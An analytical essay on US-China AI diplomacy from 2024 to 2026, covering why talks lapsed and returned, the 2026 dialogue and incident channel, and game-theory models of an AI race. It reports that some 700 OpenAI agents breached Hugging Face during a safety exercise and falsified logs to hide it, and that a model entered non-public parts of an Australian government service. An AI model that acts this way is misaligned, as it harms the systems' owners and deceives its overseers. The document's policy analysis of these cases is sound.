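- September 24: Michael Kratsios, the White House's science policy chief, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI.
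- December 9: the network of safety institutes also dropped "safety" from its name.

Most of these decisions concerned American regulation or international bodies. None of them formally closed the channel with China, but the administration never held the second round. In October 2025 Trump and Xi agreed on a one-year trade truce in Busan, South Korea, but no talks on AI safety followed. Geopolitechs reports that for most of that year, when American and Chinese negotiators discussed AI, they discussed chips.

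By the time of the Security Council meeting, the American position had moved much further than the Chinese one. In Geneva, China had already called for UN leadership, so China Focus exaggerates when it says the two countries had swapped roles, with China now endorsing multilateral oversight and the United States opposing it.

### The new administration and DeepSeek

The change of government fits these dates better than any other explanation. In May 2024, RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, warned that a second Trump administration might suspend the AI talks (RSIS 2024). Sullivan told the Los Angeles Times that he had urged the incoming team to continue the dialogue. He said its members had a "far more laissez-faire" view and did not seem particularly interested.

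Some of the new officials rejected the idea that AGI was imminent, which had made the talks seem urgent. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, called the idea "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong", according to Transformer. David Sacks, then the AI czar, said that winning the race meant that "the world runs on the American technology stack". Officials who see AI as an industry like any other will see China mainly as a competing supplier and the dangers that worried the scientists as remote, so they have little reason to spend time on an emergency line to Beijing.

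But the change of president does not explain why China was excluded from the San Francisco meeting before Trump took office, or why the talks returned in 2026 while he was still president.

DeepSeek released R1, a model that came close to the best American ones at a much lower cost, on the day Trump took office. Trump revoked Biden's order within hours of becoming president, so the decision almost certainly came before anyone in the new administration had considered R1. But R1 gave them a good argument for the policy. Sacks soon said it showed Trump had been right to revoke the order, because the order "hamstrung" American companies. R1 may have had more influence on the Action Plan six months later.

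A shrinking lead can make US officials want fewer delays at home, because they fear that China will overtake them. It can also give them more reason to agree on precautions with China, if they expect it to have dangerous models soon. According to Geopolitechs, this second concern helped bring Washington back to the subject in 2026. The gap in months was about the same in 2026 as in 2025, so its size cannot explain why the policy changed.

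### Lobbying built on the race with China

Transformer traces AI companies' warnings about China back to 2017, when the Chinese government published a plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030. According to the New Yorker, Sam Altman of OpenAI warned American intelligence officials that year about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said that OpenAI would need billions of dollars of public money to compete. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told senators that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would cause American companies to fall behind Chinese ones.

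Palantir and Scale AI, which sell AI to the armed forces, wanted the Pentagon to spend more on it. The Pentagon's request for AI funding rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. Other companies wanted less regulation. In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website opposing SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety tests for powerful models. The site warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI".

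On January 21, 2025, Alexandr Wang, the head of Scale AI, took out a full-page advertisement in The Washington Post telling Trump that "America Must Win the AI War". OpenAI's proposals for the AI Action Plan mentioned China more than 30 times, including in arguments for building data centres faster and loosening copyright rules. By then the industry had allies in the White House, including Kratsios, a former managing director at Scale AI, and Krishnan, a former partner at Andreessen Horowitz.

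Transformer discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly called Open Philanthropy, a foundation that is concerned about catastrophic risks from AI and appears in the story. Still, most of the evidence is public: advertisements, testimony, official submissions and the careers of officials.

Lobbying alone cannot explain the timing, because it was already well under way when Biden met Xi at Woodside. But the lobbyists were much closer to power in 2025. Most of them were trying to influence American laws and budgets, and few of Transformer's examples concern talks with Beijing, so the effect on talks was probably indirect. The argument "We can't regulate because China won't" persuades only people who believe China cannot be brought to an agreement, so a company that relies on it has a reason to sustain that belief.

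In spring 2026, after Senator Bernie Sanders discussed AI risk with Chinese scientists on Capitol Hill, the head of the American Edge Project, a Meta-funded advocacy group, accused lawmakers like Sanders of "walking right into" a Chinese propaganda campaign.

American talk of a race also weakened the people in China who wanted more safety rules. Samm Sacks, a researcher at the think tank New America, was at a conference in Shanghai when the Action Plan came out in July 2025. Its first sentence says the United States is in a race for global dominance in AI. A Chinese participant said this made it very hard for anyone in China to argue for guardrails.

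### A harder line among people worried about AI risk

Some of the people who worried most about AI came to believe that the safest course was for the United States to stay well ahead of China. Dario Amodei is the clearest public example of this change. In 2017, while at OpenAI, he warned that a race between the United States and China could "create the perfect storm for safety catastrophes to happen", according to The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*.

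Amodei, by then running Anthropic, favoured an "entente strategy" in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. A group of democracies would develop powerful AI quickly while denying advanced chips to their rivals. They would then offer authoritarian countries a share of the economic benefits in return for becoming liberal democracies. Countries that refused would face a militarily superior coalition. This plan put off any deal with China until it had lost the race, whereas the scientists at the International Dialogues on AI Safety wanted an agreement before anyone won. In March 2025 Anthropic asked the Trump administration to keep strict controls on chip exports to China.

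Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a similar argument in *Situational Awareness* (2024). The essay warned that "the free world's very survival is at stake" and called for a trillion-dollar programme of data centres and power plants. Aschenbrenner then started a fund that invested in such industries and now manages more than $1.5 billion. This gives him a financial stake in the race, though it doesn't make his argument wrong.

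The idea of controlling AI through chips predates both essays. An algorithm is easy to copy, but advanced chips are physical objects that only a few companies can make. In 2018, *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, by Miles Brundage, Shahar Avin, Jack Clark and others, drew attention to the importance of computing power. According to the Cairo Review, the aim shifted around 2021 and 2022 from preventing misuse by anyone to holding back China.

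Jason Matheny's career connects the two aims. He studied existential risk at Oxford and by 2020 was urging Congress to restrict exports of chipmaking equipment. A national commission on which he served recommended tighter controls in 2021. He then worked in the White House, where, according to the WIRED investigation, the planning for the 2022 controls took shape. The documents show him gaining influence more than changing position. Open Philanthropy also funded the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) and RAND, two research centres that influenced Biden's policy.

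People worried about AI risk always disagreed about China. Helen Toner of CSET argued for years against exaggerated fears of Chinese AI. Critics of racing said it made sense only if superintelligence was very likely to be easy to control. Some supporters of racing answered that they would accept some risk of AI escaping control to avoid a future under Chinese AI, which they thought could be about as bad.

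This harder line did not prevent talks. Biden imposed the chip controls a year before Woodside, and Chhabra and Sullivan worked on both the controls and the talks, so they evidently thought the United States could pursue both at once. The controls were still Chinese officials' main grievance in Geneva, and the essays of 2024 probably left coordination with fewer advocates in Washington. But after January 2025 power passed to people such as Sacks, who thought it better for Chinese AI to run on American chips. Coordination lost more ground after the safety hawks left government, which suggests that they had not been the main obstacle.

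### Geneva and the loss of trust

The disappointment in Geneva did not end the talks in the summer of 2024. The promise of a second round and the nuclear statement both came later. Geneva probably did more damage after the election, because the new administration inherited a dialogue that had met once, achieved almost nothing, and was therefore easy to drop.

The experience of dealing with China also left former officials much more pessimistic about dialogue than the researchers who attended unofficial talks. For *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*, Kimmel surveyed seven former American officials who had taken part in dialogues with China and six people from the unofficial talks or AI safety. They rated 12 possible topics for an official dialogue from 1 to 5, both for value and for the chance of real progress. Both groups thought cooperation would be valuable, but the former officials saw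 a better-than-even chance of a productive dialogue on only two topics, nuclear risk and the use of new AI models to repair flaws in open-source software. The other group was more hopeful about nearly every topic. The survey is weak evidence because it covered only 13 people, mostly Kimmel's contacts, but it fits what Sullivan and Center say.

In *Inflection Point in an Era of Distrust*, the Chinese expert Xiao (2026) argues that the proposals lost prominence because American documents began to describe AI as a matter of national security rather than a general-purpose technology. Each side then judged any proposal first by whether it would help the other. Xiao adds that Western governments tend to think rules and openness can build trust gradually, whereas China tends to want trust before it cooperates. For example, if Washington proposes joint testing to build trust, Beijing may refuse until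 it trusts Washington.

Distrust in Washington extended beyond Trump's party. When plans for new talks emerged in 2026, Richard Blumenthal, a Democratic senator, told Semafor that China might not be "a trustworthy partner" and that cooperation would probably lead to intellectual property theft.

But relations were already bad before the talks began. In February 2023, a few months after imposing its first big round of chip controls, the United States shot down a Chinese spy balloon. Biden and Xi still agreed to AI talks that November. The trade truce of October 2025 eased relations without bringing those talks back. Distrust is therefore a poor predictor of when the two governments will meet, though it helps explain why they achieve so little when they do.

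### What carried on, and what ended the decline

Coordination lost support mainly among American officials. The unofficial meetings continued, and Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, counts 12 such dialogues between China and the West, according to Kimmel. Chinese research institutions launched their own network on AI safety the same week the United States refused to sign the Paris declaration. In March 2026 the Safe AI Forum, which organises the International Dialogues on AI Safety, met Chinese scholars at Fudan University in Shanghai to compare the two countries' rules for frontier models.

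China Focus compares this record with cooperation on climate change, which depended on presidents and their envoys and shrank sharply when Trump withdrew support in his first term. The privately funded AI talks did not depend on the White House in that way.

Interest in the most serious risks even grew in China, where researchers were publishing about 60% more papers a month on frontier AI safety in April 2026 than in June 2025, according to Concordia figures in The Korea Times' *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China* (2026). But only five of the ten leading Chinese developers published safety test results with any of their releases over the past year.

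The proposals' decline in Washington ended in spring 2026. On April 7 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model it withheld from the public because of its hacking skills. The Los Angeles Times reported that officials in both capitals were alarmed, and by the end of the month AI was on the agenda for the coming summit between Trump and Xi. Tech Policy Press' *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* notes that well-known commentators such as Thomas Friedman and Sebastian Mallaby were also urging the two countries to cooperate.

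Opinion in the government changed gradually. After Sanders's meeting with the Chinese scientists, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that the real threat to AI safety was letting any country but the United States set the global standard. Within about a week, the Wall Street Journal reported that Bessent would lead talks on AI with China. Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, said in May that there was still "almost no support from U.S. policymakers" for formal discussions, because they believed the winner of the race would take all.

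This recovery is the best test of the competing explanations. Trump was still president, and the companies were spending more on lobbying than before. The American lead was about the same size, nothing had changed the failure of the Geneva meeting, and neither government trusted the other much more. The main change was that officials had seen a model that might help someone break into banks and government databases, and they expected China to have a similar one soon.

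The proposals most likely lost prominence because the 2025 change of government brought in people who thought the worst dangers of AI were remote. The argument for racing China was already familiar in Washington, and few people in the new administration had a reason to resist it until Mythos alarmed them. A summit was coming anyway, which made it easier to act on that alarm, so Mythos may not fully explain the renewed official interest. But if that interest came mainly from fear of one model, it could fade again after a year with no new cause for alarm.

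## What did the two governments agree in 2026, and how would their incident channel work?

In September 2026 the United States and China announced that they had agreed on an official dialogue on AI and a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. Each government described the agreement in a few sentences. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, who leads the American side, has said much more in speeches and interviews, including some things neither government has put in writing.

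### Why the talks returned

Claude Mythos Preview, the Anthropic model that alarmed officials in Washington and Beijing in April, can write code that exploits software flaws to break into systems, which had mostly been work for skilled hackers. Anthropic gave the model only to selected organisations, so that they could repair their software before anyone attacked it with something similar. Officials may have been a little more alarmed than the evidence justified. In June, Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence and found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, but could not tell whether Mythos was much better in practice at finding them.

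Bessent worried that such models would next reach non-state actors, which include criminal gangs and terrorists. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* quotes him telling CNBC, around the time of the Beijing summit in May, that the two countries would set up a protocol "to make sure non-state actors don't get ahold of these models". Washington could not solve that problem alone, because Chinese developers were only months behind and might well publish the weights of a similar model.

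Chinese officials became alarmed later, and for a different reason. In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute writes that Beijing at first took Mythos for American hype, or for a pretext to deny China access. Then it began to worry that American companies would build powerful hacking tools, keep them from China, and leave Chinese telecoms, infrastructure and logistics exposed. Bessent wanted to keep such models out of the wrong hands, but Beijing feared that its own defenders would be denied them too. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, suggested in the same forum that Washington consider letting China share in the defensive uses.

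Others explain the return of talks by who is ahead in the race. According to Asia Times (2026), Chinese state media and commentators said in July that the Trump administration wanted to talk because it feared China was gaining the upper hand. Kyle Chan of Brookings argues nearly the opposite in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, saying that Trump feels sure the United States is ahead, which gives him room to approve discussions. Trump's public remarks fit Chan's account better. After the Beijing summit he told Fox News that "we are leading China by a lot", though this is weak evidence because he would probably have said it even if he feared falling behind.

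### Beijing, May

Trump and Xi met in Beijing in mid-May. On May 19, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said they had agreed to start a government-to-government dialogue on AI. The White House had published its account of the summit, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), two days earlier, but according to Geopolitechs, the White House had not yet formally announced a dialogue on AI.

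Americans learned about the dialogue from television. Trump told Fox News that he and Xi had discussed AI guardrails, and that he wanted some even though it was "a little hard" to put them on while the two countries were competing. Treasury Secretary Bessent's protocol for keeping AI models away from non-state actors also came from an interview. At that point, China had officially announced a dialogue, while Trump and Bessent had more or less confirmed it in interviews.

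### Washington, September

The dialogue's first session took place before the two presidents met again. Bessent and China's vice premier, He Lifeng, held talks in New York on September 20, mostly about trade. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) has only one sentence about AI. Four days later, China's commerce ministry called the session the two countries' first AI dialogue, as Roytburg (2026) reports in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*. It was the first under Trump, but officials had already met about AI in Geneva in 2024.

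The commerce ministry also said that the dialogue comes under the existing trade consultations, with Bessent and He in charge, according to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. This has practical advantages, since the trade teams already know each other and both men can reach their presidents. But neither runs an agency that tests AI or defends computer networks, and a trade dispute could now interrupt the AI talks as well.

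The two presidents' public remarks gave little sign that they were about to agree on anything. On the morning of September 24, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China took the same position. He added, "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" (the Department of Justice). A few hours later, standing beside him, Xi said both countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control.

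The written results came out after the visit ended. The American text is the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), whose passage on AI appears in Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). China published a list of eight outcomes through its state broadcaster. On AI the two texts match closely:

| | American text | Chinese text |
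|---|---|---|
| Dialogue | The two countries "established" a Super Intelligence Dialogue | The two sides agreed to establish an AI dialogue |
| Subject | Risks and benefits | Risks and benefits |
| Next meeting | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Incidents | Agreed to establish a channel for "SI incidents" | Agreed to establish a channel for AI incidents |
| Terminology | The leaders agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" | Nothing |

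The difference over terminology is the most visible and probably the least important. Trump dislikes the phrase "artificial intelligence", and the White House uses "SI", for superintelligence, as a new name for it. Trump wrote that Xi seemed to like the new term. China's foreign ministry said it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, but kept saying "artificial intelligence". Nobody on the American side appears to limit "SI incident" to superintelligent systems, which would exclude all of today's AI.

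Neither text defines an incident, obliges either government to report one, or gives a date for opening the channel. Neither mentions non-state actors, who were Bessent's main reason for talking in May. An incident channel helps after something has gone wrong, but keeping dangerous models away from terrorists would require each country to restrict what its companies release, and neither government committed to any such restrictions.

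Bessent told CNBC that he hoped to discuss protocols covering runaway AI agents and non-state actors, according to the Hong Kong Economic Journal. Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports that future talks might also cover the spread of cyber and biological weapons to such groups. These are American hopes for the agenda, and China's published list includes none of them.

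At a press briefing in Beijing on September 28, a foreign reporter suggested to Guo that the arrangement, a narrow deal on safety and early warning, reflected American thinking more than China's preference for broad, multilateral rules. According to etnet, a Hong Kong financial news service, Guo did not dispute this description, but replied that the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI and that China was also willing to keep talking to Washington.

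According to China's list, the two armed forces also agreed to sign a memorandum soon on crisis communication and prevention. It is not about AI, but it could matter in an AI emergency. If an AI system did something that looked like a military attack, officials would have to decide whether to use the AI channel, the military one, or both.

### Shenzhen, November

On November 10 Bessent gave the fullest American account of the dialogue's purpose. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he wanted it to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two sides to share good practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. He also warned that their interests would not always coincide. Six days later, just before the Shenzhen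 summit, the Commerce Department tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips.

Trump and Xi met on November 19 at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. They again took different public positions on AI. Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026) reports that Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for human control. According to VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, Trump called AI "almost completely good" but said it had "some bad elements" that needed watching.

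Bessent alone reported the most striking result, an agreement between the presidents on human involvement in military decisions. He told CNBC about it the day after the meeting and counted it among the main achievements of Trump's trip. VOA found no such agreement in any written statement released after the talks. By contrast, the White House included the 2024 agreement on human control of nuclear weapons in its written account of Biden's last meeting with Xi.

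Bessent also described the agreement in three different ways in one interview, quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He first referred to human involvement in "any military decisions that SI makes". He then said AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", and later that no "major military operation" should start without a human.

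The first version would forbid a drone from picking out and attacking a single truck on its own. The second probably would not, because attacking one truck is not a major action. Under the third, a general could approve an offensive in the morning and leave thousands of such decisions to machines for the rest of the day. Either army could accept the third version without changing much. Without a text, nobody outside the room can tell which version Xi agreed to, or whether he would call the conversation an agreement.

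Even the word "involved" is vague, because an officer who approves every AI recommendation within two seconds is involved but decides very little. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that China's army wants AI to speed up its decisions so it can act before its opponents. Liao thinks commanders under pressure will come to rely on AI recommendations unless governments define which decisions people must make themselves.

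Both governments had promised another round of the AI dialogue in November. United Daily News, a Taiwanese newspaper, reported that they had set it for November 27 and that their teams were deciding the agenda and participants. No other outlet appears to have given that date, and it is unclear whether the meeting took place. If it did not, the governments missed their deadline, unless they count the presidents' conversation in Shenzhen as that round.

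Trump and Xi expect to meet for the fourth time this year in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. They are due to discuss mainly trade, including tariff cuts on about $30 billion of goods in each direction and what to do about the tariff truce. In September they extended the truce by only two months past its November 10 expiry. Neither government has announced an AI agreement for Miami. But Bessent and He run both the trade and AI talks, so if the truce collapses in January, the AI dialogue will probably suffer too.

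### How a warning would travel

Some people have compared the incident channel to the "red telephone" of the Cold War. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, points out that nobody has explained which incidents would justify using it or what each side would tell the other. In November Bessent still described it as something the countries were setting up. A telephone would be the easy part anyway. For a warning to do any good, five things have to happen:

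1. A company notices that its AI system has done something serious. The big American developers monitor their models, though imperfectly.
2. The company tells its government. Triolo told VOA that both governments would first need systems at home that require large AI companies to report serious incidents. The September texts mention no such requirement.
3. Officials decide whether the event is serious enough to pass on. The two governments have published no threshold.
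4. One government contacts the other. Both have agreed to create a channel for this, but have not said who will staff it.
5. The government that receives the message decides whether to believe it and how to respond. Neither side has published anything about this.

So the agreement covers the fourth step and, so far, none of the others.

The first step would work much better for American models than for Chinese ones. OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to models that they run themselves, so they have some chance of noticing when one misbehaves. Chinese companies can monitor their own services too, but most of them also publish their models' weights. If a gang in a third country downloads a model from DeepSeek or Moonshot and uses it to attack a bank, the developer won't see it happen. A channel that depended on companies' reports would therefore mostly carry American companies' reports of problems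 with their own models, and the US government might lose patience with that.

Experts have proposed quite different triggers for the incident channel. Triolo thinks a likely trigger is an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other online resources in either country. Chan expects the two sides to concentrate on events that do serious physical or economic harm. His example, an AI system that accidentally attacks a hospital and forces it to close, would fall under both proposals.

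Triolo's and Chan's triggers differ in other cases. OpenAI has disclosed that in June one of its models entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service, apparently without reaching any patient's records. If the service had been Chinese, Triolo's trigger would have required a warning and Chan's probably would not. If a company's trading system caused a market crash without breaking into anything, the reverse would be true. Neither trigger would clearly apply if a spy stole a model's weights, although the investor Stephen Wu, quoted by The Straits Times, says an agreement might cover a stolen model.

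A low threshold such as Triolo's produces early but frequent warnings, and staff who get a trivial alert every week will start to ignore them. With a high threshold such as Chan's, the warning may arrive only after the hospital has shut down. The governments could instead use two levels, with a routine notice for any break-in and an urgent call once somebody could get hurt.

Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, separates accidents and unexpected behaviour during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. The distinction affects which government can send the message. After an accident, the developer's home government may have a mistake to admit. That government may not know about a deliberate attack by criminals, so the government of the country under attack has to ask for help in tracing them.

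Triolo thinks the channel would need its own technical staff, whom governments could place in their existing AI safety institutions or in new regulatory bodies. The American testing centre, CAISI, would be an obvious candidate. Technical staff, unlike the Treasury secretary, could judge within minutes whether a list of internet addresses made sense, but they could not order anyone to hold back a response. Sisson therefore wants news of any incident affecting nuclear command systems, or infrastructure of similar importance, to reach both countries' leaders quickly.

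**What to keep secret.** Triolo expects the channel's survival in tense periods to depend on how well it protects sensitive information. A useful warning may reveal what an unreleased American model can do, or which software flaw the agents exploited, and the same flaw may exist in thousands of American networks. If Beijing asks about a break-in, it reveals that someone got in and how long its defenders took to notice. Chan suggests starting with limited technical exchanges that expose nothing sensitive, but warns that distrust could hinder even those, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

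### If the Hugging Face agents had hit China

The best real case for testing the channel is July's breach of Hugging Face by about 700 OpenAI agents, which were supposed to be taking part in a safety exercise. According to a Reuters report that VOA cites, the agents then tried to hide the breach by falsifying logs. Clement Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, told the UN Security Council that safeguards on closed American models blocked his team when it turned to them for help. According to Roytburg, the team fought off the attack with an open-weight model from China.

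If the same agents had instead entered the network of a company that runs hospital computer systems in a Chinese province, neither government would have known at first. OpenAI would have thought it was running a test, and the falsified logs might have supported that belief for a while.

The hospital company would probably notice first. Its engineers would see hundreds of intruders working together and covering their tracks, perhaps from computers in the United States. They would report this to the Chinese authorities, who would see nothing to suggest an accident and would have no way of telling OpenAI's agents from an American intelligence operation.

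Officials in Washington, meanwhile, would know nothing until OpenAI told them, and OpenAI would first have to work out what its agents had done. Its managers might also hesitate to report the incident. Bessent has said that OpenAI's management, not a group of agents, is responsible for the Hugging Face breach, and Trump's chosen guardrail is the Department of Justice. Holding companies responsible gives them a good reason to prevent such accidents, but also a reason to consult lawyers before telling the government, unless the rules treat prompt reporting leniently.

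So Beijing could know about the break-in hours or days before Washington did. Bessent describes a channel in which each government reports serious incidents involving its own models, but in this case Beijing would need to ask Washington about the incident rather than wait for a report. The September texts would allow this, since they refer only to communication. But if Beijing asked too early, American officials could truthfully say only that they didn't know, and Chinese officials might think they were lying. It would be better for the Americans to promise an answer by a certain time and then call every large AI company.

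Once OpenAI had found the cause, American officials would have to decide whether to send a formal warning. Under Triolo's trigger they would send one immediately, but under Chan's they might wait to learn whether any hospital had been harmed, even though Beijing would know that and they would not.

The hardest step is then to convince the other government that the incident was an accident, since a government that had attacked the hospitals on purpose would say the same. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher who wrote about the channel in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in November, thinks it is unclear how either government could assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way.

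Suppose Chinese officials put the chance of an accident at 30%. If Washington would claim an accident just as readily after a real attack, its claim should leave their estimate unchanged. The claim would be more credible if Washington also listed the accounts the agents used and gave the exact minute at which OpenAI would shut them down, and the intrusion stopped at that minute. An attacker would rarely want to take these steps, because it would lose its access. If a government would take them 80% of the time after an accident and 20% of the time after an attack, the officials' estimate should rise to (0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2), or about 63%.

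These numbers are invented, and 63% would still leave officials in Beijing worried. But the calculation shows that a bare denial does very little to persuade the other side, and that adding details it can check helps a lot. A security agency would most want to withhold those same details. If officials had agreed beforehand on what a warning should contain, they could send it quickly. Otherwise, they would be arguing with their own lawyers and intelligence services while the agents were still inside the hospitals' computers.

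Australia's experience is only partly encouraging. When an American company's model got into a government service there, the matter ended in public explanations rather than a crisis. But Australia is an American ally and had little reason to suspect an attack. The Chinese government would be much harder to convince with the same explanation.

### Is a line without rules only a symbol?

LaRoche calls the channel "a step in the right direction", but he also gives the main reason to doubt that it will work. The two countries have no shared criteria for when an incident deserves a warning and no common understanding of how to respond to one, so one of them could still mistake a technical failure for an attack.

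An empty promise might even do harm. Before September, Beijing would have concluded nothing from Washington's silence after a strange break-in, because nobody expected a call. Now that a channel exists on paper, Chinese officials may expect one. They could take silence as a sign of guilt when the real reason is that an American company hasn't noticed what its AI agents are doing.

Supporters reply that the rules can come later, and that two governments that never talk will not write any. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026), a commentary for the Institute for Security and Technology, a California think tank, argues that Washington and Beijing need "a habit of talking". Sisson expected no breakthrough in November but thought even a modest agreement could provide a foundation. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology had a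 still more modest goal, which he considered the realistic one. He wanted each side to begin explaining how it sees the risks and what it can do at home to reduce them.

Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks the September results may be close to the most that relations between the two countries allow. China is behind in AI but close enough to believe it can catch up, which makes any deal difficult. Even so, he thinks talks could help both governments understand the dangers and build some confidence. If he is right, a channel with few rules is the only kind available for now.

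The supporters have the better case, provided that the two governments improve the channel. Even without a threshold, it would help when both governments know that something has happened and want to find out what. It would help least when only one of them knows, because nothing obliges that government to call. Much of the remedy is easy and reveals no secrets. Each government could name the people on duty, send a monthly test message, and agree to give a first reply to any question within an hour, even if only to say that officials are looking into it. They could do this before agreeing on what counts as an incident.

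## Does game theory say that talking can slow a race?

So far the US-China AI dialogue and its incident channel consist of talk, because neither government has promised anything the other could enforce. Whether such talk can slow a race depends on what each country would do if it believed the other. Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. It gives a clear answer once you decide how much each country values each outcome, but modest changes to those values can reverse the answer.

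### Three games

Suppose the United States and China each choose once, without seeing the other's choice, whether to race towards superintelligence or hold back. The table shows three ways they might value the four possible outcomes. Higher numbers are better, and the American number comes first in each pair.

| | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt | Chicken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3, 3 | 5, 5 | 3, 3 |
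| Only the US races | 5, 0 | 3, 0 | 5, 1 |
| Only China races | 0, 5 | 0, 3 | 1, 5 |
| Both race | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, racing is the better choice whatever the other country does. If China holds back, the United States gets a payoff of 5 by racing and 3 by holding back. If China races, the United States gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. China faces the same choice, so both race and get 1, though each would get 3 if both held back. Talk alone doesn't change this, because a country that believes the other's promise to hold back still does better by racing.

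Penalties would help, but an agreement with penalties is more than talk. Repetition could also help, because countries that expect to play again can each threaten to race in every later round if the other cheats. With these payoffs, a country that cheats gains 2 points once and loses 2 in each later round, so restraint can last if there is always at least a 50% chance of another round. Talks help here by letting each side explain what it would count as cheating. But people who think superintelligence would settle the contest for good don't expect another round.

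The stag hunt takes its name from a story about two hunters who can catch a stag together or a hare alone. In the AI version, each country does best to hold back if the other holds back and to race if the other races. Mutual restraint and a race are therefore both stable outcomes, meaning that neither country can do better by changing only its own choice (a Nash equilibrium). Both countries prefer mutual restraint, but each fears being the only one to hold back.

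Talks can reduce that fear. If the United States thinks China will hold back with probability q, holding back is worth 5q on average and racing is worth 3q + (1 − q), so holding back is better once q is above one third. If talks raised each side's confidence in the other from 20% to 40%, they could therefore end the race without any enforcement. A promise is more credible here than in the prisoner's dilemma, because a country that expects the other to hold back has no reason to break its own word. But a promise still isn't proof, because a country that had already decided to race would make the same promise to get the other to hold back, which would raise its own payoff from 1 to 3.

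In the game of Chicken, two drivers head straight for each other and the one who swerves loses. If the AI race works this way, the worst outcome for each country is that both race. In the stable outcomes, one country races and the other gives way, and each would rather be the one that races. Talk can prevent the worst outcome if it settles who gives way. But each country is most tempted to say "we will race whatever you do", and if both say it and feel bound by it, both will race. If they settle nothing and each chooses at random, in the proportions that leave the other indifferent between racing and giving way, each races two thirds of the time and both race 44% of the time.

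The January 2025 advertisement telling Trump that America must win the AI war would make some sense in a game of chicken, where it might persuade China to give way. It would do harm in a stag hunt, because it would make Chinese officials less confident that the United States would ever hold back.

### How much danger turns one game into another?

People who think superintelligence would be safe are playing a different game from people who think it would probably kill everyone. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong by someone who teaches philosophy, shows how the prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt as p rises. Here p is the probability that whoever builds superintelligence loses control of it, with catastrophic results for both countries.

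Let the outcome in which nobody builds it be worth 0, winning safely 1, losing to a rival's safe system −1, and catastrophe −9. If both countries race, each has an even chance of finishing first. The average payoffs are then:

- both hold back: 0
- race alone: (1 − p) − 9p, or 1 − 10p
- both race: −9p, because the chances of winning and losing cancel out
- hold back alone: −(1 − p) − 9p, or −1 − 8p

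If a country expects the other to hold back, it will race only if racing alone is worth more than 0, which is true when p is below 10%. At 10% the country no longer gains by racing alone, and above 10% the game is a stag hunt.

| Chance of catastrophe | Both hold back | Race alone | Both race | Hold back alone | Confidence needed to hold back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0 | 0.5 | −0.45 | −1.4 | No amount is enough |
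| 10% | 0 | 0 | −0.9 | −1.8 | 100% |
| 20% | 0 | −1 | −1.8 | −2.6 | 44% |
| 50% | 0 | −4 | −4.5 | −5 | 11% |

The last column, calculated from the same payoffs, shows how likely the other side must be to hold back before a country should do the same. This minimum probability is (1 − p)/(9p). When p is just above the crossover, a country would have to be almost certain that its rival will hold back, so talk would rarely be enough. When p is 20%, it would need to be only about 44% sure.

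In general, the crossover comes at a risk of W/(W + D), where W is the value of winning and D is the harm from a catastrophe. That is 1% if D is 99 times W, and 50% if the two are equal. According to the post, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have both put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10% or more, which would bring them to the crossover for the values above. A reader replied that, for an individual leader, winning might mean living more or less forever instead of dying of old age. Anyone who thinks that way has a much larger W and would accept a larger risk.

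The post also correctly points out that the crossover doesn't depend on how bad it would be to lose. However, the worse losing would be, the harder it is to reassure a country. If losing were worth −5 instead of −1, the crossover would stay at 10%, but at a 20% risk each country would need to be 71% sure of the other instead of 44%.

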